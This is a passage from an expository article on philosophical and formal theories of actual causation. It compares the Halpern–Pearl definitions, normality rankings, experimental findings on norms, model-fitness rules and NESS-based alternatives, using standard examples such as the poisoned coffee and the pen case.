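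### How the definitions are related

All three definitions count every but-for cause as a cause. If changing one variable removes the effect, then AC2 holds with W empty, and the safeguards are trivially satisfied. Hitchcock's active-route test, by contrast, can reject a but-for cause. Suppose one switch turns on two lamps, and either lamp alone would light the room. The room would be dark if nobody had flipped the switch, so the flip is a but-for cause of the light. But to test the route through the first lamp, we have to hold the second lamp on, and the room stays lit. The same happens with the other route, so neither is active.

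For causes that are not but-for causes, each revision is stricter than the one before. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* proves that any event that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause by itself under both the original and updated definitions. Caltais and colleagues restate the corresponding result from Halpern's 2016 book, that any part of a cause under the updated definition is a cause by itself under the original.

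Neither result holds in reverse. A's loading of the gun is a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one. For the other result, Halpern uses Brad Weslake's example of a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on, and the first switch seems to have nothing to do with it. The original and updated definitions count its position as a cause because they let us suppose that the second switch was also at 1, in which case the lamp would depend on the first. Under the modified definition, it isn't even part of a cause, because turning the lamp off requires moving the second or third switch, and moving either one to 0 is enough.

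The definitions also differ over whether a cause can have several members. Eiter and Lukasiewicz and, independently, Hopkins proved that a cause under the original definition always has just one. Halpern and Pearl claimed the same for the updated definition, but Halpern (2008) showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that they were wrong. Under the modified definition, causes with several members are common, as in the fire and election examples.

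The definitions assume a finite number of variables. Suppose an effect occurs if and only if infinitely many events in an endless series occur, and every event in the series does occur. No finite set of these events satisfies AC2, and any infinite set that satisfies it still does after we remove one member, so under AC3 the effect has no cause. Halpern and Pearl tentatively suggest a revised AC3 for such cases.

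None of the three definitions makes causation transitive. In a story of Hall's, Billy has a disease that is unpleasant but not fatal. A doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't. One dose cures him, but two would kill him. Monday's treatment caused the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment didn't cause him to be alive, because he would have survived without it whether or not he got a dose on Tuesday. Both links are but-for dependences, so all three definitions count them as causation. The definitions avoid implying that Monday's treatment caused Billy to be alive only because they don't infer causation from a chain of causes.

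### How hard is it to decide what caused something?

Because the definitions are exact, we can estimate how much work they take to apply. Suppose a model has fifteen two-valued variables besides the candidate cause and the effect. Under the modified definition, we either freeze each variable or leave it free, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, contingencies to try. Under the first two, we can leave each variable free, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3¹⁵, or more than fourteen million. For each contingency that satisfies clause (a), we may then have to check all the subsets in clause (b).

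Complexity theory makes this comparison precise. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence we can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Problems in the larger class Σ₂ᴾ can be harder, because checking the evidence may require showing that something holds in exponentially many cases.

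| Definition | Is this single event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or NP-complete if all variables have two values | No set with several members is ever a cause |
| Updated | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved the complexity results for the original definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) proved those for the updated definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, and Halpern proved those for the modified one. The differences come from what the clauses require. The modified AC2 requires only that some contingency exists, so producing one is enough to show that the clause holds. The original and updated definitions add a condition on every subset, which usually puts them in the harder class. When the candidate cause has several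 members, we must also show that no smaller part of it would do. D₂ᴾ combines these two tasks at the harder level, and D₁ᴾ combines them at the easier level.

Even the easier level is hard in practice. Until recently, exact programs could find only a single smallest cause, and only in models with two-valued variables and known equations. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) introduced a faster, approximate search for all the causes under the modified definition, which also handles variables with more than two values and models that involve chance. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gave the first algorithm that provably lists every cause and nothing else, and showed that it is practical for models with up to 15 variables. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*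 (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a score for each event by sampling contingencies rather than searching them all. Under certain conditions, the exact score is positive if and only if the event is an actual cause, but a limited sample can miss a cause that only a rare contingency reveals. For fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures combine, Caltais and colleagues proved that causation can be decided quickly under the modified definition but is NP-complete to decide under the other two.

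### Why Halpern changed the definition again

Halpern's main argument for the modified definition, which also has the advantage of lower complexity, is that it fits the way we defend causal claims. To defend the claim that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point out that her rock hit it and his didn't, which are facts about what actually happened. We don't usually mention what would have happened if Billy had stayed at home.

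He also argues that the modified definition avoids many counterexamples without extra variables or further principles. One is Weslake's lamp, and another is an election that A wins against B by 17 votes to 2. Under the first two definitions, the two votes for B are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if we add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. This is because we can suppose that eight of A's supporters voted for C, which leaves A with nine votes, B with two and C with eight. If one of B's supporters had then also voted for C, A and C would have tied. Under the modified definition, the votes for B are not causes, whether or not C is a candidate.

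Jill's railway switch gives a similar result. Suppose the model has variables for whether each track is blocked, and neither track is blocked. Under the first two definitions, the flip that sent the train left is a cause of its arrival, because we may suppose that the right track was blocked. Halpern and Hitchcock had excluded such contingencies as less normal than what actually happened. But their restriction doesn't help if both tracks are blocked and the train never arrives. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so we may still suppose that the right track was clear, which makes the flip a cause of the train's failure to arrive. The modified definition doesn't count the flip as a cause in either case, because it doesn't let us change whether a track is blocked.

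Under the modified definition, many events that people ordinarily call causes are only parts of causes. Halpern concedes that the older definitions arguably have an advantage here, because they count the match and the lightning each as a cause. In 2005, he and Pearl had argued that holding variables fixed at their actual values would sometimes miss genuine causation. Schaffer's individualism supports the same objection, since it holds that each vandal's throw is a cause of the broken window.

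Halpern answers that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes. One of his own examples, from Clark Glymour and colleagues, suggests that this isn't always so and that the disagreement is not mostly about words. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first person, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise, the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so they go on the round-up.

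Under the modified definition, only the first person's vote is a cause. If the second person had switched, the other four would all have voted against the first, and the outcome would still have been the round-up. Halpern's intuition is that both votes for the round-up were causes, and he can get this result by adding variables for which rule decided the vote. Without those variables, the second person's vote is still part of a cause, because if the second and third people had both switched, the majority would have chosen the campfire, and neither switch would have been enough alone. But this also makes the third person's vote part of a cause, even though that person voted against the round-up. So we can't read "part of a cause" as "cause" whenever the modified definition seems too strict.

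Halpern is less sure what to say about two companies that pollute a river. A dumps 100 kilograms and B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes under all three definitions. If it took 50, each is a cause under the first two definitions and part of a cause under the modified one. If it took 80, A's pollution would have been enough alone, but B's would not. The modified definition then counts only A as a cause. Under the other two, B's status depends on what A could have dumped. If A could have dumped only 0 or 100 kilograms, B is not a cause. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause, because B's 60 kilograms would then have made the difference. According to Halpern, one would typically want to treat B as a contributing cause in law, but it is hard to see why that should depend on which smaller amounts A could have dumped. He suggests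 handling the case with degrees of responsibility and blame instead.

The modified definition sometimes gives the same unwelcome result as the others. Suppose we describe Jill's railway with one variable for whether the train takes the left track and another for whether it takes the right. The train didn't take the right track. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that she never flipped the switch, the train takes neither track and never arrives, so all three definitions count the flip as a cause of its arrival. Halpern responds that we should disregard this possibility because a train that fails to take the track its switch is set for is much less normal than what actually happened.

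## Why can two cases with the same equations get different verdicts?

All three Halpern–Pearl definitions use only a model's equations and the actual values of its variables, so they give the same verdict on two stories that share these, even when people judge the stories differently. The standard example, known as bogus prevention, comes from a 2007 paper by Hitchcock, who adapted it from Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote, which would have neutralised the poison if there had been any. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people say that the antidote did not cause the survival, because it had nothing to neutralise.

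Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Only poison without antidote would kill the victim, so S = R or B, and both R and B are 1. In the forest fire case, either lightning (L) or a match (MD) could have started the fire (FF), so FF = L or MD, and both L and MD are 1. If we rename L, MD and FF as R, B and S, the two models are identical.

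The original and updated definitions count the match as a cause of the fire, so they also count the antidote as a cause of the survival. If the assassin had used the poison, survival would have depended on the antidote. Under the modified definition, the match and the antidote are each only part of a cause.

Someone who agrees with Lewis that there is no firm verdict about symmetric overdetermination could deny that the match is a cause, which would remove the conflict between the two cases. But the verdict about the two assassins is firm, and Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss a second story with the same equations. Two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first adds an antidote, and the second, who would never risk the victim's life, adds poison only once the antidote is in. Let A be 1 if the first adds the antidote, P be 1 if the second leaves the poison out,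 and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then P = not A and S = A or P, which are the equations for the assassins with survival in place of death. If we hold fixed that the poison went in, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Most people, though by no means all, say that it wasn't a cause, since the poison was there only because of the antidote.

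### Ranking situations by how normal they are

In 2005 Halpern and Pearl let a modeller exclude contingencies that seemed too far-fetched. In 2008 Halpern argued that no fixed list of exclusions would be enough. Suppose a hospital has a hundred doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. We want to say that this doctor's failure caused Billy to stay ill, and that the other ninety-nine doctors' failures didn't. So we must consider the possibility that the assigned doctor treated Billy and ignore the possibility that another did. But any of the hundred could have been assigned, so which possibilities we should ignore depends on what actually happened.

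Halpern's solution uses an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event might have been avoided, they tend to change what was exceptional and leave the routine alone. If someone leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually heavy traffic, people blame the traffic, not the decision to leave at 5:30 instead of 5:20. Halpern gives every situation a rank, with 0 for the most normal, and adds a condition to the definition. When we alter the actual situation to test a cause, the result must be at least as normal as what actually happened. His ranking for the hospital is:

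| Rank | Situation |
|---|---|
| 0 | No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him |
| 1 | One doctor is assigned and treats him |
| 2 | One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him |
| 3 | One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him |

The actual situation has rank 2. The condition allows us to suppose that the assigned doctor treated Billy, which has rank 1, but not that another doctor did, which has rank 3. Halpern also allows situations exactly as normal as the actual one, because of cases like a 6–5 vote. If all ways of voting are equally normal and only strictly more normal situations were allowed, none of the six winning votes would be a cause.

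In the bodyguard case, however, Halpern's ranking produces a tie that conflicts with his verdict. He gives rank 0 to coffee with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to coffee with only one of them, and rank 2 to coffee with both. He concludes that the antidote is not a cause, because a situation where the assassin poisons the coffee is less normal than the actual one. But on this ranking, the actual coffee, with only antidote, and the imagined coffee, with only poison, both have rank 1. The condition allows ties, so the antidote is still a cause.

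Halpern and Hitchcock avoid the tie by letting some situations be incomparable. Each variable has more and less typical values. One situation is more normal than another if some variables have more typical values in it and none have less typical ones. If each situation is more typical than the other in some respect, they are usually incomparable, meaning neither is at least as normal as the other. "Typical" covers what happens often, what morality, law or local policy requires, and how a machine or an organ is meant to work.

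| | What happened | What we must suppose | Is it at least as normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Lightning and a dropped match, both atypical | Neither | Yes, more normal |
| Coffee | No poison (typical) and an antidote (atypical) | Poison and no antidote | No, incomparable |

So the match is a cause and the antidote isn't. Neither is the assassin's restraint, since testing it requires the same supposition. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive, although it sounds true that the victim survived because the assassin changed his mind. The ranking also works for the case of the two conspiring bodyguards, because the second would not normally add poison to a drink without antidote.

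Some readers objected that poisoning people is typical of assassins. If we accept this, both things that happened were atypical, the supposed situation is more normal than the actual one, and the antidote becomes a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that poisoning is morally wrong and unusual from the victim's point of view, which is enough to keep the verdict. But how often assassins poison people seems irrelevant, since what matters to most of us is that there was no poison in this cup.

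Other philosophers distinguish normal from abnormal states differently. Peter Menzies and, in a different way, Hitchcock in 2007 take the default to be how a system would develop if nothing disturbed it, as a moving body keeps moving in a straight line. Menzies also lets defaults affect which counterfactuals are true, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock keep the equations unchanged and use normality only to decide which suppositions count.

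### The gardener and the Queen

Lewis had to count the Queen's failure to water the flowers, as well as the gardener's, as a cause of their death. Let G be 1 if the gardener waters the flowers, Q be 1 if the Queen does, and D be 1 if the flowers die. The equation is D = not G and not Q. G and Q play the same role in it, and both failures are but-for causes.

Ranking situations by how normal they are can separate the two cases. To test whether the gardener's failure is a cause, we suppose that he watered the flowers and the Queen didn't. If watering them was his job, this is more normal than what happened, so his failure is a cause. To test the Queen's failure, we suppose that she watered them and he didn't. Queens don't typically water strangers' flowers, so this is less normal than what happened, and her failure is not a cause. Norms other than duties can play the same role. *Absence and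 Abnormality* gives the examples of an alarm clock that makes someone late by not going off and a man who causes shock by not wearing a yarmulke in a synagogue.

Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to say that one event is more of a cause than another. They grade each cause by its most normal witness, which is a situation that shows the effect's dependence on that cause. In one of their examples, a match lit aboard a ship ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer Lloyd's loses a lot of money, and an unstable executive kills himself. The suicide depends on the match only if there is rum near it, something else flammable near the rum, a Lloyd's policy on the ship and an unstable executive, all of which are atypical. For the suicide to depend on the insurer's loss, only the executive's instability is needed. The loss therefore has a more normal witness and is more of a cause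 than the match, which fits the common feeling that causation weakens along a chain.

With grades available, the ranking can represent most of the views philosophers have taken of omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock's example is a neighbour who doesn't water some flowers in hot weather:

- If not acting is always more normal than acting, omissions are never causes, as Beebee holds, and only the heat killed the flowers.
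- If watering is as normal as not watering, the neighbour's failure is a cause. It may be a lesser cause than the heat, as Hall's view suggests, or as good a cause, as Lewis thought. But then so is every other neighbour's failure.
- If the ranking depends on what the neighbour had promised or was expected to do, so does the verdict, as Sarah McGrath argues.

A ranking that can reproduce every view can't be used to decide which is right. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this, since they wanted a way to represent such disagreements and left the choice of norms to further argument. That choice can be hard. Someone who always ranks inaction as more normal has to decide whether holding one's breath in a cloud of poison gas is an action. Jonathan Livengood asked about a neighbour who is known to be unreliable but whom the homeowner has asked to water the flowers. If people no longer expect her to do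 it, does her reputation for negligence let her escape responsibility? Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she is no less to blame, but that people would call her less of a cause because they would hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing her.

### What experiments found

The best-known evidence for the role of norms comes from a 2008 experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser. In their story, a philosophy department's receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors must buy their own, though in practice both groups take them. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message, and there are no pens left. Participants rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem, from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). The average was 2.2 for the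 professor and −1.2 for the assistant.

The professor and the assistant are both but-for causes, because the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking predicts the different verdicts because the professor's best witness is more normal than the assistant's. The professor's is a situation where only the assistant takes a pen, which follows the rules, while the assistant's is a situation where only the professor takes one, which breaks them.

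Justin Sytsma, Livengood and David Rose later repeated the study using a scale from 1 to 7. They also tried a version in which professors are also allowed to take pens. The table converts Knobe and Fraser's averages to the same scale by adding 4.

| | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Repeat of the same story | 4.05 | 2.51 |
| Both may take pens | 3.0 | 3.53 |

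In the repeat, the difference was statistically significant but much smaller, and the professor's average rating was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale. The repeat is therefore better evidence of a difference between the two people than of agreement that the professor caused the problem. In the last row, the assistant's rating rose by about one point when the professor's action became permissible, although nothing about the assistant had changed.

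"The problem" is a loaded phrase, but later studies found similar effects without such language. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several of them and distinguishes two effects. When an outcome needs two events, people call one of them more of a cause if it is abnormal, and less of a cause if the other event is abnormal. In one study of the second effect, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and his two dice total more than a certain number. He flips heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin if he had needed more than 11 than if he had needed more than 2, although the coin was equally likely to land heads in both versions. The second effect disappears when either event would have been enough to win. The researchers found the same pattern in a case where Suzy and Billy set off a motion detector,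 and Billy's presence was abnormal because he was breaking a rule by being in the room.

To explain these patterns, Icard and colleagues assume that people imagine alternatives at random but imagine normal events more often. Suppose C and A both happened, and people imagine C happening with probability c and A with probability a. When they imagine C absent, they keep A as it was and check whether the effect disappears. When they imagine C present, they let A vary and check whether the effect occurs. C's causal strength is the probability that the check succeeds.

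If the effect needs both events, removing C always removes it, and C produces it only when A is also present. The strength is then (1 − c) + ca. If either event is enough, removing C never removes the effect, because A happened, and C always produces it, so the strength is just c. Here are the results if we give normal events a probability of 0.9 and abnormal ones 0.1:

| C | A | Both needed | Either enough |
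|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 0.19 | 0.9 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 0.91 | 0.1 |

The middle column contains both known effects. The last column shows no effect of A's normality on C, but it contains a new prediction, that when either event is enough on its own, people will call an abnormal one *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues confirmed this in two experiments. Halpern and Hitchcock's grading doesn't predict it, because when either the lightning or the match could have started the fire, the only witness for each is the situation with neither, so the two always tie.

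The middle column also implies that C's abnormality should raise its rating much more when A is also abnormal (from 0.19 to 0.91) than when A is normal (from 0.91 to 0.99). Knobe and Icard report support for this from a study with 1,008 participants. Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, also found an interaction between the two norm violations, in studies of moral norms with 1,000 people and of norms of proper functioning with 3,000.

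Norms almost certainly affect what people say about causes, but it is less clear why. People may hear "Who caused the problem?" as a question about blame, or they may want to blame someone they disapprove of. *Following the FAD* reports experiments in which people's answers to several versions of a simple story fitted neither the updated Halpern–Pearl definition nor the normality-based theories of Hitchcock and, later, Halpern and Hitchcock. The paper suggests that ordinary causal claims are close to claims about responsibility.

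### Is one of the models unfit?

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer gave a different answer in *Cause without Default* (2017). They argue that the simple model of the bodyguard case is bad because it leaves out whether the antidote neutralises any poison, so they change the model rather than add norms to the definition. If N is 1 when the antidote neutralises poison and 0 otherwise, the equations become N = B and not R, and S = R or N.

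These equations have the same form as those for Billy's late rock, which are BH = BT and not SH, and BS = SH or BH. The antidote corresponds to Billy's throw, and the assassin's restraint corresponds to Suzy's rock hitting the bottle. Under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions, therefore, the restraint caused the survival and the antidote didn't. This fits common sense better than the ranking's result, which is that the restraint wasn't a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves say that adding such a variable is arguably better than using normality here.

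Adding a variable can also produce wrong answers. If we add one for a fire started by the match alone, the forest fire gets the same equations, and the match is no longer a cause. So this approach needs rules about which models are fit for judging causes. Jenn McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, surveys the main proposals, which include these:

- different variables must stand for distinct events, so that any combination of their values is possible;
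- the model must represent only possibilities that we take seriously;
- it must include enough of the situation's structure; and
- its verdicts must be stable, so that they don't change when someone merely adds or removes a variable.

The first rule may explain what went wrong when one variable represented whether Jill's train was on the left track and another represented whether it was on the right. A single train can't be on both, so the variables aren't distinct, and we can discard the model in which her flipping the switch was a cause of the train's arrival. But if there could have been a second train, both tracks could have been occupied, so the variables are distinct and the flip is a cause again. We can therefore apply the rule only after deciding what else could have happened.

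The second rule would exclude the Queen, since nobody takes seriously the possibility of her watering the flowers. But McDonald points out that if we decide which possibilities are serious, then we partly decide what causes what. The norms that Blanchard and Schaffer wanted to keep out of the definition could then still affect the verdict through the choice of model.

The third rule is the one that requires N. Blanchard and Schaffer ask for enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald objects that without an account of what is essential, we can apply this rule only by relying on our intuitions about causes. Her replacement doesn't mention causes. It says that a model must include every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables, provided that the enlarged model is still accurate. A variable added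 between two others partially mediates if the later one still depends directly on the earlier one as well as on the new one. N partially mediates because the victim's survival depends both on whether there is poison and on whether the antidote neutralises it. If the later variable no longer depends directly on the earlier one, the new variable fully mediates between them, as Suzy's rock hitting the bottle does between her throw and the shattering. Leaving out a full mediator is harmless, and we couldn't include every such event anyway.

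This gives a reason to add N beyond the fact that it produces the right verdict. It also distinguishes a patrol that stops a burglar from one that guards a street where nobody attempts a burglary, the kind of case that led Hall to argue for defaults. But a fire started by the match alone would also partially mediate between the lightning and the fire. To exclude it, McDonald presumably has to use the first rule and say that such a fire is not distinct from the fire itself.

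Adding N doesn't help with the two conspiring bodyguards, because their antidote did neutralise some poison. If we hold fixed that the poison went in, the victim would have died without the antidote. A defender of better models could accept the verdict that the antidote saved the victim, since people disagree about this case, whereas hardly anyone thinks an antidote can save someone from poison that isn't there.

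The fourth rule, stability, seems more like a test of the others than a separate rule, and McDonald says few philosophers think it could work alone. Halpern argues that stability follows if we build normality into the definition. Another way to avoid conflicting verdicts is to count one event as a cause of another if it is a cause in at least one fit model. A second fit model with the opposite result would then not overturn the verdict, but the verdict would depend entirely on which models are fit.

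### Is causation itself partly a matter of norms?

No choice of variables will explain the different verdicts in the pen case. The professor and the assistant each did something without which the problem would not have arisen, and an accurate model has to represent both facts. If the professor was a cause and the assistant wasn't, norms must help to determine what causes what. Otherwise both were causes, and norms affected only which one people were willing to name. Lewis would have said that both were causes, since he had nothing to say about why we call one cause "the" cause. The original ratings are awkward for him because participants tended to reject the claim that the assistant caused the problem, rather than merely preferring to mention the professor. But their answers don't count against him if they were answering a question about blame.

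Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their theory makes token causation partly subjective, value-laden and dependent on context. In their view, token causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". The equations represent what would happen under each intervention, which is objective once we have chosen suitable variables. Token causation is a more specialised notion that people use after the fact to assign responsibility. Halpern and Hitchcock agree with Lewis that there is an objective structure and that practical interests affect which causes we pick out. They disagree only with his view that token causation is part of that structure.

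Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that this view works only if we can identify the relevant norm before we know what caused what. The rule about pens meets this requirement, but "don't cause problems" doesn't, because we can't tell who broke that rule until we know who caused the problem.

McDonald argues in *Norms in Actual Causation* that our causal judgments can be sensitive to norms without causation itself depending on them. A theory should fit our intuitions about cases, but it should also fit the intuition that causation would be much the same if humans had never evolved. A theory doesn't fit that intuition if it lets a department's stationery policy help determine what caused what. Norms can also conflict, as when an action is common but wrong, and choosing between them would bring in still more human interests.

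Her alternative is that causation holds relative to a range of background possibilities. The professor's action was a cause relative to the possibility that the professor took no pen and the assistant did, and the assistant's action was a cause relative to the possibility that the assistant took no pen and the professor did. Both relations exist whatever anyone thinks, and norms only affect which one we attend to. This view explains the experimental results as well as Halpern and Hitchcock's theory does, and it keeps causation independent of us. However, it no longer gives a plain answer to whether the assistant caused the problem.

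Hitchcock and Knobe defend a role for norms on different grounds. They ask why we would need a concept of token causation if we already knew how everything in a situation depends on everything else. They answer that the concept helps us find the best place to intervene, which is usually the thing that went wrong. For example, telling professors to stop taking pens is a more sensible remedy than telling assistants to stop. McDonald replies that we may have a concept because of how it originated, not because it serves a purpose. People learn about causes partly from single episodes, by noticing that one thing touches another or happens just before it. The concept could have developed from such cues without any help from norms, even if adults now use it in a way that is sensitive to them. Her reply leaves open whether the adult concept is itself normative.

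Halpern and Pearl's definitions make causation relative to a model, which they don't see as a defect. In his 2008 paper, Halpern argues that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about which model is right. An investigator of an ordinary forest fire takes oxygen for granted and gives it no variable, so it can't be a cause in that model. Oxygen can be a cause if the model includes it, as an investigator of a fire on Mount Everest might well choose to do. The formal definition doesn't determine which model is right, but people can use it to state exactly where their models differ. Halpern and Hitchcock say the same about normality. A lawyer who claims that a defendant did or did not cause some harm has to defend a view of what was normal, and others can criticise that view on rational grounds.

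This is a good defence where people disagree about the facts or are interested in different things. It is less convincing in the bodyguard case, where the models with and without N are both accurate and their users can agree on everything that happened or would have happened. Hall objects that merely enriching a model in this way should not change what caused what.

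## What do later definitions change?

All three HP definitions count an event as a cause if the effect depends on it under some permitted contingency. Many later definitions instead require that the cause helped to guarantee the effect. This revives an idea from the regularity analysis, which Lewis had set out to replace.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The best-known version comes from law. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested it in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from 1985 as the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. On this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the effect and would not have been sufficient without it. When several soldiers shoot a prisoner at once, one soldier's shot, his aim and the prisoner's position are together sufficient for the death, but without the shot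 they aren't. So each shot is a cause, although the death doesn't depend on any one of them.

The test seems to count preempted backups as causes again. Suppose someone poisons a victim, and someone else shoots the victim dead before the poison works. A lethal dose looks sufficient for death. A defender can reply that it is sufficient only if the victim is still alive when it takes effect. Halpern agrees that this matters but doesn't see how the test can take it into account, because the test doesn't define "sufficient". He finds that the test also has trouble with the Suzy and Billy case.

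Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, supplies the missing definition by treating each structural equation as a bundle of causal laws that run from cause to effect. An event c directly NESS-causes an event e if:

- c and some set W of actual facts together guarantee e by e's own equation, whatever values the remaining variables take; and
- W does not guarantee e by itself.

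One event NESS-causes another if a chain of direct NESS-causes connects them. Halpern offered a different formal version in 2008, but Beckers rejects it because it fails in a very simple case. If the first assassin doesn't shoot and her partner does, Halpern's version doesn't count the partner's shot as a cause of the death.

On Beckers's version, Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, and the hit guarantees that the bottle shatters, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw could guarantee the shattering only through his rock hitting the bottle, which never happened, so his throw is not a cause. The poison is not a cause for the same reason.

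This version disagrees with the HP definitions about a variant of the loaded gun. The prisoner dies if B fires the gun that A loaded or if C fires another gun, and C will fire only if B doesn't. B doesn't fire, so C does. The updated HP definition counts A's loading as a cause, because if B had fired, the death would have depended on the loading. Under the modified HP definition, the loading is part of a cause, together with B's not firing. The loading is not a NESS-cause, because nobody fired the gun A loaded, and this is surely the better answer.

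Chains, however, make causation transitive again. The boulder's fall guaranteed that the hiker ducked, and ducking guaranteed that he survived, so the fall NESS-causes his walking on. Beckers and Joost Vennekens had already proposed a remedy, before they noticed that their theory was related to Wright's. For an event to be a cause, they required that some alternative to it would not have NESS-caused the same effect. The boulder's staying put would also have guaranteed the hiker's survival, so its fall is not a cause. Their definition combines a chain, much like Hall's production, with a weak kind of dependence.

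Unfortunately, the remedy also means that the first assassin's shot no longer counts as a cause. If she had held her fire, her partner would have shot, so her holding fire would have NESS-caused the death as well. Beckers and Vennekens tried to justify such verdicts by appealing to probabilities. Beckers later proposed comparing paths. On his definition, c is a cause of e if c NESS-causes e along some path, and some alternative to c would not have done so along that path or any part of it. The assassin's shot kills directly, whereas her holding fire would have killed through her partner, so the shot is a cause. The boulder's fall is still not a cause, because its absence would have secured the hiker's survival directly, and a direct connection has no variables in between, so it trivially counts as part of any path.

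One can also handle preemption by looking at the order of events. One definition in *Towards a General Framework for Actual Causation Using CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2014) ignores any causal law that applied only after the effect had occurred. Billy's throw is therefore not counted as a cause, because the bottle was already broken when his rock arrived. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, look for the action in a sequence that brought the effect about, and they include effects that build up continuously, such as a reactor core overheating. They give two definitions of such a cause, prove them equivalent, and show that the causes pass a modified but-for test: if we remove the cause and any actions it preempted, the outcome no longer follows. For example, if neither child throws, the bottle does not break. But their framework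 represents a scenario as a list of actions performed one after another, so it is less suited to two events that happen at the same instant.

None of this settles how large a contribution must be to count as a cause. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes Jane, who gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, and Julie, who gives him a whole one. The NESS test and the modified HP definition count only Julie as a cause, since any sufficient set must include her dose, which is enough without Jane's. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes a cause too, because her half would then complete a lethal dose whatever Julie did. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options. It also seems odd to deny that Jane is a cause if she gave 99% of a lethal dose, though few people would object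 if she gave 1%. Dyrkolbotn avoids drawing a line by counting every contribution as a cause.

### How strong must sufficiency be?

Pearl had appealed to the NESS idea when he introduced his definition, but the later HP papers relied mainly on examples. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers 2021) returns to the idea and combines six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity. The two most important here are weak and strong sufficiency. A set of facts is weakly sufficient for an effect if bringing those facts about produces the effect when everything else follows its usual equations. It is strongly sufficient if it produces the effect through a network of intermediate variables, whatever the variables outside the network do.

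Beckers proves that one of the twelve resulting definitions, which uses weak sufficiency in the actual context, is equivalent to the modified HP definition. None of the twelve is equivalent to the original or updated HP definition. This supports the modified definition better than a list of examples does, because it shows that a definition built to fit examples also follows from a simple idea about causes.

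Beckers nevertheless prefers strong sufficiency. On the resulting definition, X = x causes an effect if two conditions hold. First, X = x, together with some other actual facts, is strongly sufficient for the effect along some network. Second, some other value of X, together with the same facts, is not strongly sufficient for the effect along any part of that network.

This makes a difference in a case that Rosenberg and Glymour raised against Halpern. A gang leader shoots a victim, and his obedient followers shoot at the same moment because he does. Any one bullet would have killed. Nobody would have fired without the leader's decision, so his shot is a but-for cause. It is the only cause among the shots under the modified HP definition, because a follower's shot makes no difference alone and adding it to the leader's violates minimality. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable".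 On Beckers's definition every shot is a cause, since each was enough to kill and its absence was not. A follower who put a bullet in the victim's heart did help to kill him on any ordinary understanding, which counts against defending Halpern's result by separating responsibility from causation.

The definition also gives the result Halpern wanted for the ranch vote without adding variables. The first two voters' agreement is sufficient for the round-up, and neither vote is sufficient alone, so both are causes. The three votes for the campfire are not causes, because they are not necessary parts of any sufficient set. In the two-officer case, the major's order is sufficient by itself, while the sergeant's is sufficient only given what the major does, so only the major's order is a cause.

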